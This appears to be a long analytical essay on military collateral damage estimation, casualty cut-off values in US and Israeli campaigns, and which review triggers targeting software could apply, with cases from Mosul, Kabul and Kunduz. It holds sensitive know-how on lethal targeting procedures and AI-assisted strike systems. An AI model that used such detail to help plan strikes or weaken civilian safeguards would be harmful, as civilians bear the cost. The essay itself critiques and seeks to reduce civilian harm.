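A result of "5 High" means that every estimate the analyst made, for day, night and any special event, is above the cut-off. An estimate equal to the cut-off counts as low. Under the 2015 rules, a 5-High target was automatically a "sensitive target" and went through Sensitive Target Approval and Review. The defence secretary or the president then had to approve the strike, unless orders had delegated the decision to someone lower in the chain of command.

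The reviewer's seniority depends on how authority is delegated as well as on the cut-off value. Two campaigns could use the same formula and the same limit of five, but an estimate of nine could go to the president in one and to a general at a regional headquarters in the other.

A target could also become sensitive with a low casualty estimate or none at all:

- If planners couldn't keep the weapon's effects from crossing into another country, the strike had to go through the review.
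- A possible release of chemical, biological or radioactive material could send it there, even when the casualty estimate was low.
- So could widespread, lasting or severe damage to public health or the environment, including the flooding that might follow damage to a raised canal.
- Commanders could also classify a target as sensitive because of the likely political consequences.

The border rule is the easiest of these to automate, since a system can compare a hazard area with a map. The others need specialists. If a strike could release a toxic cloud, for example, the analyst sends the target and the planned weapon to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which models the spread. An automated process that flags this hazard must therefore allow much more than 30 seconds for an answer.

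Sending a decision up the chain did not forbid the strike. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders that the mission, the law, the rules of engagement and the risk to friendly forces may outweigh the estimate. French doctrine is similar. *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), from CICDE, the French forces' joint doctrine centre, presents the method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework".

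It is hard to establish how much the extra review changed in practice. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the American-led task force against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that when he needed authority above the limit, he would phone General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, sometimes in the middle of the night, and ask him to approve a strike with up to 15 expected casualties. Gersten said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best. When there was time for a proper discussion, Gersten said, it took hours.

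A perfect record of approval could mean that Gersten called only when he had a strong case, so the limit had already screened out weaker strikes. It could also mean that the calls added a delay and a senior name but no scrutiny. An investigator couldn't tell which from one officer's recollection or from a log that recorded only "referred, approved", and would need to know which strikes Gersten dropped because he didn't want to ask.

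### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs call estimates made with their own method "perishable", and they tell analysts and commanders not to treat the values as "ground truth", an exact science or flawless data. A level 5 result must never be presented as a precise casualty count. The method's accuracy is still disputed, and studies in 2010 and 2018 called for checks against real-world results, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*.

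An estimate can go out of date in minutes or over months. Before a strike, commands should check that the images used in the estimate are no more than 90 days old, though the force commander can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. That limit may be reasonable for the position of a building, but images that old can't show who is inside today. An automated system should therefore record the age of each input separately, because a recent video feed doesn't update a three-month-old survey of the neighbourhood.

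The method also excludes people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. The two figures beside the truck belong in this category, so an analyst could have followed every step correctly and still forecast zero civilian harm.

Analysts assume that weapons work as designed, and they don't account for secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. In March 2017 an American strike on two snipers in a building in west Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. The general who approved the strike did not know that so many people were in the building, and the investigating officer found that the general would have refused if he had known. More accurate calculation would not have accounted for the explosives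 or revealed the people inside.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require no formal casualty estimate for tank guns, machine guns, and most aircraft guns and small rockets, because the danger to civilians comes more from where the rounds land than from the explosion. The law still applies to these weapons. But an escalation threshold tied to the casualty estimate would never trigger for a vehicle armed with a machine gun, however many people were in the street, so designers would need a different indicator.

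Troops who have little time can use a quick version called a field estimate. A forward observer, a member of an aircrew or a controller who directs air strikes from the ground usually makes it and reports it by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. They tell commanders to ensure that the approval chain includes a certified analyst, and they normally don't authorise the refined analysis of level 4 for a field estimate. A system that receives a field estimate should keep it labelled as one, so that people can distinguish an estimate of zero civilian harm made quickly in the field from one that took an hour in an operations centre.

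Under the instruction, the method must not prevent self-defence, and commanders should not delay fire on a lawful target solely because of an estimate. Both provisions protect troops under attack, but they also mean that a high estimate of civilian harm can't by itself require a commander to wait.

The estimate's most serious limitation is that it takes the target's identification as given, so it can't catch a misidentification. Most incidents of collateral damage result from this kind of error, according to feedback from operations cited in a footnote. For an ordinary military target, the analyst counts the civilians around it and not the people inside. If intelligence officers mistake a family's isolated farmhouse for a command post, and the nearest neighbours are a kilometre away, the estimate will be zero because the family isn't counted. A low casualty estimate should therefore never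 be a reason to skip review of a doubtful identification.

### Which steps software can do

Much of the procedure already runs on computers. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine as a program that takes users through locating the target, choosing a weapon, measuring coordinates and estimating the damage. The office still listed it among the key tools in its report for fiscal year 2025. Central Command told Defense Daily that the methodology itself is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that the software needs direct input from trained analysts.

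Software is best suited to the steps an analyst could do with a ruler and a calculator. It can draw the hazard area, look up densities, multiply, compare the total with the limit and add a restriction such as "Night attack only". The Joint Targeting School gives students 105 minutes for the practical exam if they use a calculator and 90 if they use an electronic worksheet or format. The course takes about 40 hours, and students need 80 percent on both exams. Its one-hour lesson on automation comes after the exams and isn't tested, because the schools have different software. Graduates who have shown they can make an estimate therefore haven't shown they can recognise a bad one from a machine.

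Software could also keep an estimate current, which people do poorly when they are concentrating on a target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American non-profit research group CNA, proposes two ways to do this. One function would watch the area around a target and alert the crew if more people appeared. The other would compare the images used for the estimate with newer ones and point out differences. Either alert could trigger a referral.

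For moving targets, the 2015 instruction describes a technique that a computer could apply continuously. The analyst draws the hazard distance around the houses along a likely route instead of around the vehicle. A strike on any stretch of road inside one of those circles would give a high result. A system could suspend its proposal while the vehicle drove through a village and renew it on the open road, provided it allowed for the distance the vehicle would travel before the weapon arrived.

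Other steps require knowledge or authority that a program doesn't have. Somebody has to decide whether a shed is uninhabited, whether a factory serves mainly the army or the town, and whether the people at a target are there by choice. An analyst may also have to choose whether to measure to the nearest building or to the weakest one, which can give a higher casualty estimate. A weapons specialist must judge whether a smaller warhead would still achieve the aim. The commander has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive.

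Detecting civilians falls between the two groups. A Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that users of the company's targeting software can confirm or reject the civilians its AI detects before including them in the checks. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves open what happens to detections that nobody has reviewed. Under a Joint Chiefs rule for a similar problem, analysts must count human shields as protected when nobody knows whether they are volunteers. A system could likewise include each unreviewed detection in the estimate until a person rejects it. That would produce more false alarms, but it would prevent a busy operator from lowering the casualty estimate by leaving detections unreviewed.

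Even a good detector can't pick up everything that matters about a neighbourhood. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had sharply cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence while the centre was using the Maven system to develop a tool that would give field commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment. Such a tool could show the correct population density around every school, but someone would still have to find out that families had moved into one of them.

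## Choosing the casualty limit

If the two figures beside the truck are villagers, a limit of zero sends the decision to a higher commander, while a limit of five or 20 leaves it with the officer already handling the case. The danger to the villagers is the same either way, and so is the legal duty to weigh it against the military advantage. The limit determines who makes that judgment, which affects how many strikes happen and how quickly.

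### American limits since 2001

Peter Gersten, the officer who later phoned Central Command to ask for higher limits, traces the idea to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. On October 7, 2001, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar, but he drove away. Gersten told Defense Daily that a military lawyer in Florida had stopped the strike because four people were standing around Omar and nobody could prove they were bodyguards.

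Some months later, Central Command held a conference to settle such cases in advance. If the limit was six and there were four bystanders, a general could go ahead and the lawyers would have to stand down. This is one officer's recollection 20 years later, but if it is right, the limit began as a way to let commanders strike. Gersten says commanders also learned from the numbers how many civilian casualties the president and the head of Central Command would tolerate.

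In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to authorise any strike expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*. The law professor McNeal, in *Guest Post*, puts the threshold at 30 or more and says senior or on-scene commanders decided on strikes below it. Rumsfeld received more than 50 requests and approved all of them, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), which opposed the war. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) gives the threshold as 50, possibly confusing it with the number of strikes.

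Much of the screening happened at lower levels, so this record alone doesn't show that the review was a formality. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners started with more than 11,000 aim points, discarded many and changed others to reduce the harm. They briefed President Bush on the 24 to 28 targets that worried them most, and struck 20 of them.

The limit did much less to protect civilians in strikes on Iraqi leaders. American forces launched 50 of these strikes and killed none of the intended targets, while the four that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. A Pentagon source said that Central Command had not made adequate casualty estimates for all of them because it thought there was no time. The World Socialist Web Site (2004) reported that military officials said the limit didn't apply to such targets. Even if it did apply, commanders could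 not use it properly without a sound casualty forecast to compare with it.

In Afghanistan around 2010, a planned strike needed approval from the defence secretary or higher if planners expected even one civilian casualty. McNeal adds that, by some reports, this authority later passed to the head of Central Command. This rule is usually called a limit of one. In the campaign against Islamic State the limit could be zero, which Adams (2017) says meant that one expected casualty sent the strike to the defence secretary or the president. The two numbers describe the same rule, because "one" is the lowest forecast that requires referral and "zero" is the highest that does not. An engineer who coded both numbers as the same kind of threshold would get one of them wrong.

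Gersten says that limits in the later campaign depended on the target. A low-level commander typically had a limit of zero, and someone like Osama bin Laden would have had a limit of 30. Most targets had a limit of zero until the rules loosened at the end of 2016.

Who counts as a civilian also matters more when the limit is low. Adams, an American major, imagines a bomber crew that has half destroyed an Islamic State weapons store when it sees a wounded fighter on the ground. American policy counted wounded fighters as non-combatants, so under a limit of zero the second strike would go to the defence secretary for a decision. The crew gives up and the enemy recovers the weapons. Adams wants to leave wounded fighters out of the count, because the law prohibits attacking them directly but doesn't, in his view, protect them from incidental harm. The ICRC interprets their protection more broadly.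 A government's choice between these interpretations affects the number of referrals, as does its choice of limit.

### Israeli limits in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation, reproduced in part by the AI Incident Database, into how the Israeli army chose targets in Gaza. Anonymous intelligence officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each suspected junior militant. One of them said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and then rose again. The limits were far higher for senior commanders. The officers described a strike on a battalion commander that they knew would kill more than 100 civilians, and a strike on a brigade commander for which the army accepted about 300 civilian deaths.

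The New York Times reported a similar figure that December, based on military documents and interviews with more than 100 people. According to a summary of the investigation by the Israeli news site Ynet, an order at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that could each endanger up to 20 civilians. In earlier operations, officers approved most strikes only if they expected no civilian casualties. They sometimes accepted up to five, and rarely ten or more. From November 2023, the army reportedly halved the limit for low-priority targets.

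The army rejects much of this. In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target. It says it doesn't make these assessments "categorically" or strike when the expected harm is excessive. It confirmed to the Times that the rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said that its forces had consistently obeyed the law. A senior officer told the newspaper that the army believed Israel's existence was at stake and had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, so it had to let lower ranks approve them.

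RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims without access to Israeli systems. This caution applies most to claims about what operators did at their screens. The evidence for the casualty limit is better, since the Times had documents and the army admits that it changed the rules. It is still disputed whether officers weighed each strike that fell under the limit, and one officer who spoke to +972 said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

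*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that Airwars, a London-based monitoring group, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This gives some idea of the new limit's effect, but the count uses actual deaths rather than forecasts, so it doesn't show how many of the strikes officers had approved under that limit.

### What a higher or lower limit changes

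Suppose a headquarters receives 100 strike proposals in a day (the numbers are invented). Fifty are forecast to cause no casualties. Thirty are forecast to cause one to five each, averaging three, and 15 are forecast to cause six to 20 each, averaging 12. The last five are forecast to average 40 each. A higher commander has time to review ten proposals a day.

| Limit | Decided locally | Referred | Days to review the referrals | Expected casualties in strikes decided locally |
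|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 90 |
| 20 | 95 | 5 | 0.5 | 270 |

If the higher commander approves everything, all 100 strikes go ahead under any of the three limits, with 470 expected casualties. The limit then affects only who approves each strike and how long approval takes. If the commander's refusals instead halve the expected casualties among the strikes he or she reviews, the total is 235 under a limit of zero, 280 under five and 370 under 20.

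The delay can matter more than the refusals. If another 100 proposals arrive each day, the backlog grows by 40 a day under a limit of zero and by 10 under a limit of five. One reviewer can keep up only under the limit of 20. Adams warns that a decision can take days when operators have only minutes, so a low limit stops many strikes because the target has gone before the reviewer decides. At this pace, a command that wants a limit of five needs a second reviewer. Without one, it will face constant pressure to raise the limit.

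Setting more than one limit can spare the defence secretary from reviewing strikes with low casualty forecasts. A colonel might decide strikes forecast to cause up to five casualties, a general those forecast to cause six to 20, and the defence secretary the rest. The colonel would then receive 80 proposals, the general 15 and the defence secretary five.

There is some testimony that limits affect the pace of real strikes. One of the +972 officers said lowering the limit to five "made it really difficult for us to attack", because a whole family at home would exceed the limit. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower limits produce better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired air force general, replied that the zero limit against Islamic State backfired because a longer campaign gave the group more time to commit atrocities.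 Neither man offered figures. Deptula objects mainly to the delay, though, some of which comes from having too few people to review the referrals.

### Is a number a check or a permission?

A numerical limit is easy to apply consistently, because two crews with the same forecast follow the same route to approval. It also lets a commander delegate only some authority, and leaves a record that an investigator can check. Sarah Holewinski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director, told Defense Daily that without a cut-off or something like it there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable harm.

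These benefits are real but limited. A casualty limit treats two strikes the same if each is forecast to cause four casualties, however much the targets differ in military value. The record shows whether officers followed the rule, but not whether the rule or the forecast was good.

The record can also be evidence against the commander. In *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, Graham (2018) sees a tension between the treaty rules that protect civilians from being the object of attack and the International Criminal Court's power to punish commanders who recklessly cause civilian casualties. A written forecast of 12 deaths makes it hard for a commander to claim nobody foresaw them. Staying under the limit would be a poor defence, because a limit is a government's own policy and can't make an excessive attack lawful.

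Critics object that officers read a limit as permission. If Gersten's account of its origin is right, the officers are reading it correctly, because the limit was meant to establish when a general could go ahead. Brian Smith, in *Civilian Casualty Mitigation and the Rationalization of Killing* (2021), worries that orderly procedures make foreseen deaths seem acceptable. An attacker who has predicted a number of deaths and then caused them can't easily call them unintended, even if they were unavoidable. The political scientist Mathias Delori, in *The politics of emotions in contemporary wars* (2020), describes a pilot who knew his bomb would kill civilians, dropped it because the predicted number of deaths was below the limit, and still felt he had tried his best to spare civilians.

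This is a good argument against taking comfort from a casualty forecast, but a weaker one against making the forecast. Without it, the pilot would have known less about the people below and might have felt just as innocent. The better remedy is to require the person who approves a strike to write down what it will achieve whenever the forecast is above zero, so that being under the limit can't be the whole reason for approving it.

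Delori also objects that the limits value lives differently depending on where people are. He argues that Western forces accept almost no civilian deaths when they respond to a terrorist attack at home but many more when they fight abroad. Nick McDonell likewise wrote in a 2017 Los Angeles Times opinion article that the American limit "varies region-by-region for political reasons".

Some variation is defensible. The law requires attackers to weigh harm against military advantage, so a higher limit for bin Laden than for a minor commander is consistent with it. The comparison with attacks at home is also imperfect, because police there operate under stricter law. A divide between the West and everywhere else can't explain why the limit was about 30 in Iraq and effectively zero in Afghanistan. Adams's explanation is that limits are usually very low where civilian support is a strategic priority.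 This doesn't answer Delori's moral objection, because it means villagers get more protection when the attacker needs their goodwill. A government that sets different limits for similar targets in two places should have to give a reason it could defend to people in both.

The most serious objection is that the limit replaces the weighing that the law requires. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) argues that a fixed benchmark turns a judgement about context into a calculation for a commander to rubber-stamp. A limit is supposed to decide only who approves a strike, but testimony from Gaza describes one number being applied to all suspected junior militants, whatever their rank or importance. The army denies this, so the testimony can't settle the matter, but it does suggest checking whether officers ever refused a strike that was under the limit. If they almost never did, the limit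 had probably replaced their judgement.

Casualty limits can prevent only some civilian casualties. McNeal reports that civilian casualties occurred in under 1 percent of Central Command's planned operations that followed the estimation method. Failed identification caused 70 percent of those incidents, and weapon malfunctions caused another 22 percent. Only 8 percent followed from a deliberate choice to accept the harm. These figures include only the casualties the military noticed, and strict limits may be one reason the 8 percent share is so small. Still, the figures suggest that a lower limit would have prevented few of the recorded incidents.

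### Why the Pentagon dropped its limit

The Pentagon has explained the 2018 removal of the cut-off values only briefly. It said they were neither effective nor useful, and it told Defense Daily that eliminating them was among the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State. Gersten's calls to Central Command suggest that one of those lessons was that, when time was short, the cut-off added a phone call and then the ordinary law of war applied instead.

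Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who advises the Dutch group PAX, gave another reason for doubt. He said that the military never compared expected deaths with actual deaths, and that he had used old census figures himself when choosing targets for Iraq in 2003. A precise limit is of little use if the forecast might be wrong by a factor of three. But this is also a reason to improve forecasts, and a commander who uses the same forecast without a limit faces the same problem.

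According to Garlasco, civilian harm mitigation replaced the cut-off. This is a cycle that runs from training and planning, through tracking and investigating casualties, to compensation and changes in tactics. It covers far more than a casualty limit can, including errors of identification, but it has no fixed point at which a strike must stop and be referred to someone else. Woods said he might have been more relaxed about the cut-off's removal if the air force had a sound way of learning from its mistakes, which he didn't think it had. The new approach also needs staff, and the Pentagon has since sharply cut the number at its civilian protection centre.

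### When the limit is a setting in software

In a headquarters without automation, a new limit is passed on through orders and briefings. Officers ask what it means, and some keep applying the old one for a while. In software, the limit may be a single setting, and any change to it applies immediately to every waiting proposal.

Suppose 1,000 proposals are waiting, in the same proportions as before. If the limit is raised from five to 20, 150 of them, with a total of 1,800 expected casualties, at once no longer need higher approval. The person who changes the setting sees only the limit change. The ICRC, in a passage that Dorsey quotes, warns that algorithms trained on permissive rules will bring "death and destruction among civilians at greater speed and on a larger scale".

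The officers who spoke to +972 described a similar effect in identifying suspected militants. The number of people that the Lavender system marked as suspects depended on the threshold the army set, and reached 37,000 at its peak. The army says that Lavender is only a database, not a list of approved targets.

A few precautions would make changes to the limit more deliberate. Before a new limit takes effect, the software could apply it to the waiting proposals and show the commander how many strikes it would release and how many casualties those strikes would be expected to cause. The rules could require a second officer to confirm the change. A higher limit could also expire after a day or two unless someone renews it, so that a limit chosen in an emergency doesn't stay in place just because no one reconsidered it.

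None of this deals with the combined toll of strikes that stay within the limit. Forty strikes with a forecast of five deaths each add up to 200 expected casualties, but under a limit of five, none of them goes to a higher commander. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, makes the same point with much larger numbers in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. If an army suspects 40,000 people of being militants and may kill up to 20 civilians in each one's home, the rule permits 800,000 civilian deaths. That figure is a ceiling, not a forecast, and it far exceeds the number of people killed, but a per-strike limit would not prevent it.

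Planners can also stay under the limit by splitting an attack. If the limit is ten casualties, a single strike on a block of flats with a forecast of 18 would exceed it, but separate strikes on each half, with forecasts of nine each, would not. Software should therefore add up the forecasts for strikes that are close in place and time and compare the total with the limit.

### Limits on the running total

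A cumulative limit applies the same idea to a whole area or period. According to Ynet's summary, Israel set one for Gaza late on October 8, 2023, in an order that allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The army dropped the limit two days later, and officers could then approve any number of strikes they considered lawful. If each strike was expected to cause 20 casualties, the limit would have allowed only 25 strikes a day, which was hard to reconcile with a plan for thousands.

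Israeli military sources told the Times that the daily limit was a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a law professor, warned that mid-level officers might have taken it for a quota. The risk is greatest when the count resets every midnight, because an officer with 100 permitted casualties left in the evening may feel free to use them. Early strikes on minor targets can also use up the limit before an important target appears.

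A cumulative threshold works better as a trigger for review than as an allowance. Suppose the threshold is 30 expected casualties in one district over any seven days. Six strikes have brought the total to 27, and the next is expected to cause four. That is below a per-strike limit of five, but it would bring the total to 31, so the system refers the decision to a human. The reviewer sees all seven strikes together and can ask whether the results so far justify continuing. If observers have counted 40 casualties from the first six strikes, the system should use that figure and refer the case sooner.

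This need not overload the reviewers. In the example with 100 proposals, the strikes decided locally under a limit of five total 90 expected casualties. If they are all in one district and the system triggers a review each time the total rises by 30, the commander gets 23 cases that day instead of 20.

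## Choosing the other indicators: heat, doubt and change

A casualty limit covers only the people counted in the forecast, and nobody had counted the two warm figures beside the parked truck. Other indicators must detect what the forecast leaves out, but each measures something narrower than what people want to learn from it.

### Heat signatures

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and warmer objects give off more. A thermal camera measures this radiation across its field of view and turns the differences into a picture. It works without daylight, and a person on a cool road stands out because skin and clothing are warmer than the asphalt.

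An operator looks at the picture to see whether the strike would hurt anyone who should be spared, but the camera can show only that something is warmer than its surroundings. The two figures might be calves. If they are people, their heat doesn't distinguish a farmer from a soldier, and they could be friendly troops whose infrared markers the thermal camera doesn't register. A wounded fighter on the ground can look much like one lying in ambush, although the law protects only the wounded one from attack. A white flag is about as warm as the air, so it may barely show up, and from far away a pair of raised arms may cover only a few pixels.

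The camera also misses people. It records the temperature of a roof's outer surface, which usually doesn't show whether anyone is underneath. On a summer afternoon, bare ground can become as warm as skin, so people in a yard may not show up until the ground cools at night. In a crowd, bodies merge into one bright patch, and a woman carrying a child may register as a single source. A rule that counts heat sources should therefore treat one new source as at least one new person.

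A new heat source should trigger a review if it is large enough to be a person, lies where the strike could do harm, and was not in the forecast the commander approved. The system shouldn't have to establish first that the source is human, because the reviewer can do that better. To limit false alarms, an operator can label sources that have an explanation, such as a generator. A referral should not close just because a source disappears. If the two figures vanish from the picture, they may have walked away or climbed into the truck.

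The absence of a heat source is much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose planners think there is a 60 percent chance that people are inside a farmhouse. If people are there, the camera picks up some sign of them, such as someone at the door, only one time in ten. The camera shows nothing. The chance that people are inside is now:

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.57

The empty picture has lowered the chance from 60 percent to 57. In an open, cool field where the camera would detect people 95 times in 100, the same calculation gives 7 percent. An operator who knows the ground may therefore reasonably give an empty picture some weight. But software would need the detection rate for this roof, at this hour and in this weather, which nobody is likely to have measured. The safe rule is that an unexplained heat source may start a referral or raise the casualty estimate, but an empty picture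 must never cancel a referral or lower the estimate.

### What a match score means

The software that matched the truck to a vehicle type is a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes it has learned from labelled examples. It typically gives every class a score, and the scores add up to one. The class with the highest score becomes the label, and that score is the classifier's confidence.

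A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of the vehicles it scores near 0.9 are labeled correctly. Engineers check this by grouping test images by score and counting the correct labels in each group. Suppose a classifier scores 100 vehicles near 0.6 and labels 60 of them correctly. It is perfectly calibrated at that score. If it scores another 200 near 0.9 and labels 140 correctly, or 70 percent, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that score.

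A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is (100 ÷ 300) × 0 + (200 ÷ 300) × 0.2, or about 0.13. A buyer who sees only that figure can't tell that all the error comes from the highest scores, where operators are most inclined to trust the software. A rule that refers every match below 0.85 would let all 200 high-scoring matches through, including the 60 that are wrong.

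Field conditions can make the scores worse. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which the Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and current software is probably better. But the drop is large enough to justify making visibility a separate indicator, so that the system refers every identification it makes in fog or blowing dust, whatever the score. Human analysts can't be the only safeguard, since they were wrong about one time in six.

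### Why 95 percent accuracy can mean mostly wrong targets

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the objects it flags if real targets are rare. Suppose a district has 10,000 trucks, of which 100 are military, and the classifier labels 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 95 military trucks and 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so only about 16 percent of the 590 trucks it flags are military.

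The general formula is:

share of flagged trucks that are military = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, the share of all trucks that are military. The classifier flags a share s of the military trucks and, by mistake, a share f of the civilian ones. The result depends heavily on p.

| Military trucks among 10,000 | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Share of flagged trucks that are military |
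|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

"95 percent accurate" means that 95 percent of the trucks labelled military are military, as a hurried reader would assume, only when half of all the trucks are military. High accuracy can also hide missed targets. Software that labelled every truck civilian would be 99 percent accurate in the first row but would never find a target.

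The base rate also changes the meaning of a calibrated score. Suppose engineers calibrated the drone's software on test images in which half the trucks were military. A score of 0.9 in that set means odds of nine to one that a truck is military. On a road where only one truck in 100 is military, the odds before the software scores a truck are one to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 99, a probability of roughly 8 percent. This assumes that trucks of each kind look the same on the road as in the test images. A limit of 0.85 that worked near the front line may therefore be far too low in a town behind it.

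Intelligence narrows the search before the software is used, and a truck parked beside a known rocket battery has a much higher chance of being military than one in 100. Much of the confidence in the identification then comes from the intelligence. If the battery left last week, the base rate falls sharply while the match score stays at 0.9. A referral should therefore state what earlier information the identification relies on, so that the reviewer can check that too.

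### Objects the software has not learned

A classifier normally chooses among the classes it was trained on. If its camera picks up something unfamiliar, the classifier still gives those classes scores that add up to one, and the top score may be very high.

Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, describe a milder version of the problem. They work for the sensor maker Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. In one of their scenarios, software on a submarine examines a fishing boat through the periscope and can't clearly classify it as military or civilian. The display shows the operator a low-confidence warning, a request for help, and a heatmap of which parts of the image influenced each label. The operator can see that the boat's harpoon raised the score for "military"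 and can discount it.

The low score was useful here because it caused the image to be referred to someone who knew what a harpoon was for. If the harpoon had raised the military score to 0.95, a rule based on confidence alone would not have referred it. A separate indicator fixes this by measuring how far an image lies from the training examples, so that the system refers unfamiliar images even when the match score is high.

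Familiar objects can become unfamiliar during a war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms, which makes software trained on the old ones less accurate. An indicator of unfamiliarity may catch this change. But a minibus with a displaced family's luggage on the roof might resemble a military vehicle in every feature the software uses, and then neither indicator would trigger a referral.

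The reviewer also needs better evidence than the software had. In another scenario from Anneken and colleagues, a wide-area sensor guarding a military camp detects movement and assigns a rough label, such as "group of people". Close-up cameras then give the officer live footage of the group. An officer who received only the original blurred image would have little basis for disputing the label.

### People who arrive after approval

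An approval applies to the scene as someone last saw it. Comparing the current image with the approved one catches new arrivals only while a camera is covering the scene. At other times, the only protection is a limit on how old the last image can be.

A planner can estimate how long a look stays useful. If people arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one has arrived since the last look is:

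1 − e^(−rate × age)

If two people an hour come to the stretch of road where the truck is parked, the chance that someone new is there is about 6 percent after two minutes, 28 percent after ten minutes and 63 percent after half an hour. The chance stays below 5 percent only if the last look is no more than about 90 seconds old. At a market entrance with 60 arrivals an hour, the limit would be three seconds, which in practice means watching continuously until impact. The formula underestimates the risk when people arrive together, as they do when a school day ends, so planners should use the busiest likely rate, not the daily average.

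Even continuous surveillance can fail to prevent a mistaken strike. American crews followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours on August 29, 2021, before a drone strike destroyed it. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence had warned of another attack involving a car of that type. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

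Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, conducted the official review and presented its findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to errors in execution combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The crews had treated ordinary events, such as someone handing over a computer bag, as signs of a plot. Video also showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. He thought the child was easy to miss in real time unless a viewer was looking for one.

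Because software can keep looking for new people, there is a good argument for an indicator that checks for them until the crew can no longer stop the attack. Two minutes is long enough for an operator to hold fire, though probably not for a headquarters to reconsider the case from the beginning. But detecting the child wouldn't have corrected the belief that the car carried a bomb, so the crews needed a reason to doubt the target itself.

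### When the target does not match the plan

A third kind of change is a mismatch between the planned target and the observed one. The plan might describe a covered truck with an antenna, parked alone at a junction. If the drone finds an open truck with a ladder, the system should refer the case to whoever identified the target, even if the classifier gives the vehicle a score of 0.9.

This indicator fails when the description is too general. White Corollas are common in Kabul, so finding one proves very little. If one car in 20 fits a description and the city has 10,000 cars, 500 will match. Planners should ask how many innocent vehicles share each feature on the list and require at least one rare feature. If they can't name one, they should refer the match to a person, however complete it looks. Said also recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, which matter most in cases like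 this because a crew that expects a bomber can interpret almost anything as a match.

### No-strike lists and the Kunduz hospital

A no-strike list is a database of places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to commit hostile acts, but the attacker must normally give a warning first and allow reasonable time for a response. A match with the list should therefore block the strike until a commander has reviewed it with legal advice.

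In the early hours of October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked the trauma hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. MSF had given the hospital's position to all sides, most recently four days earlier, and it was on the American no-strike list.

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. Equipment failures had cut off the aircraft's email and images, and the coordinates led the crew's sensors to an open field. The crew then chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit a description from Afghan troops. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters, which had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the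 coordinates matched an entry. The gunship fired 211 shells in 29 minutes, and MSF staff phoned American officials during the attack.

MSF called the attack a war crime and demanded an independent inquiry, arguing that the armed forces could not investigate their own actions impartially. If the military's account is right, two indicators should have stopped the strike. The first was that the coordinates pointed to an empty field, while the description was of a government building. The crew resolved this conflict alone when they should have referred the decision. The second was that the target's position matched one on the list. People at headquarters failed to compare the two positions, which a program could have done in under a second.

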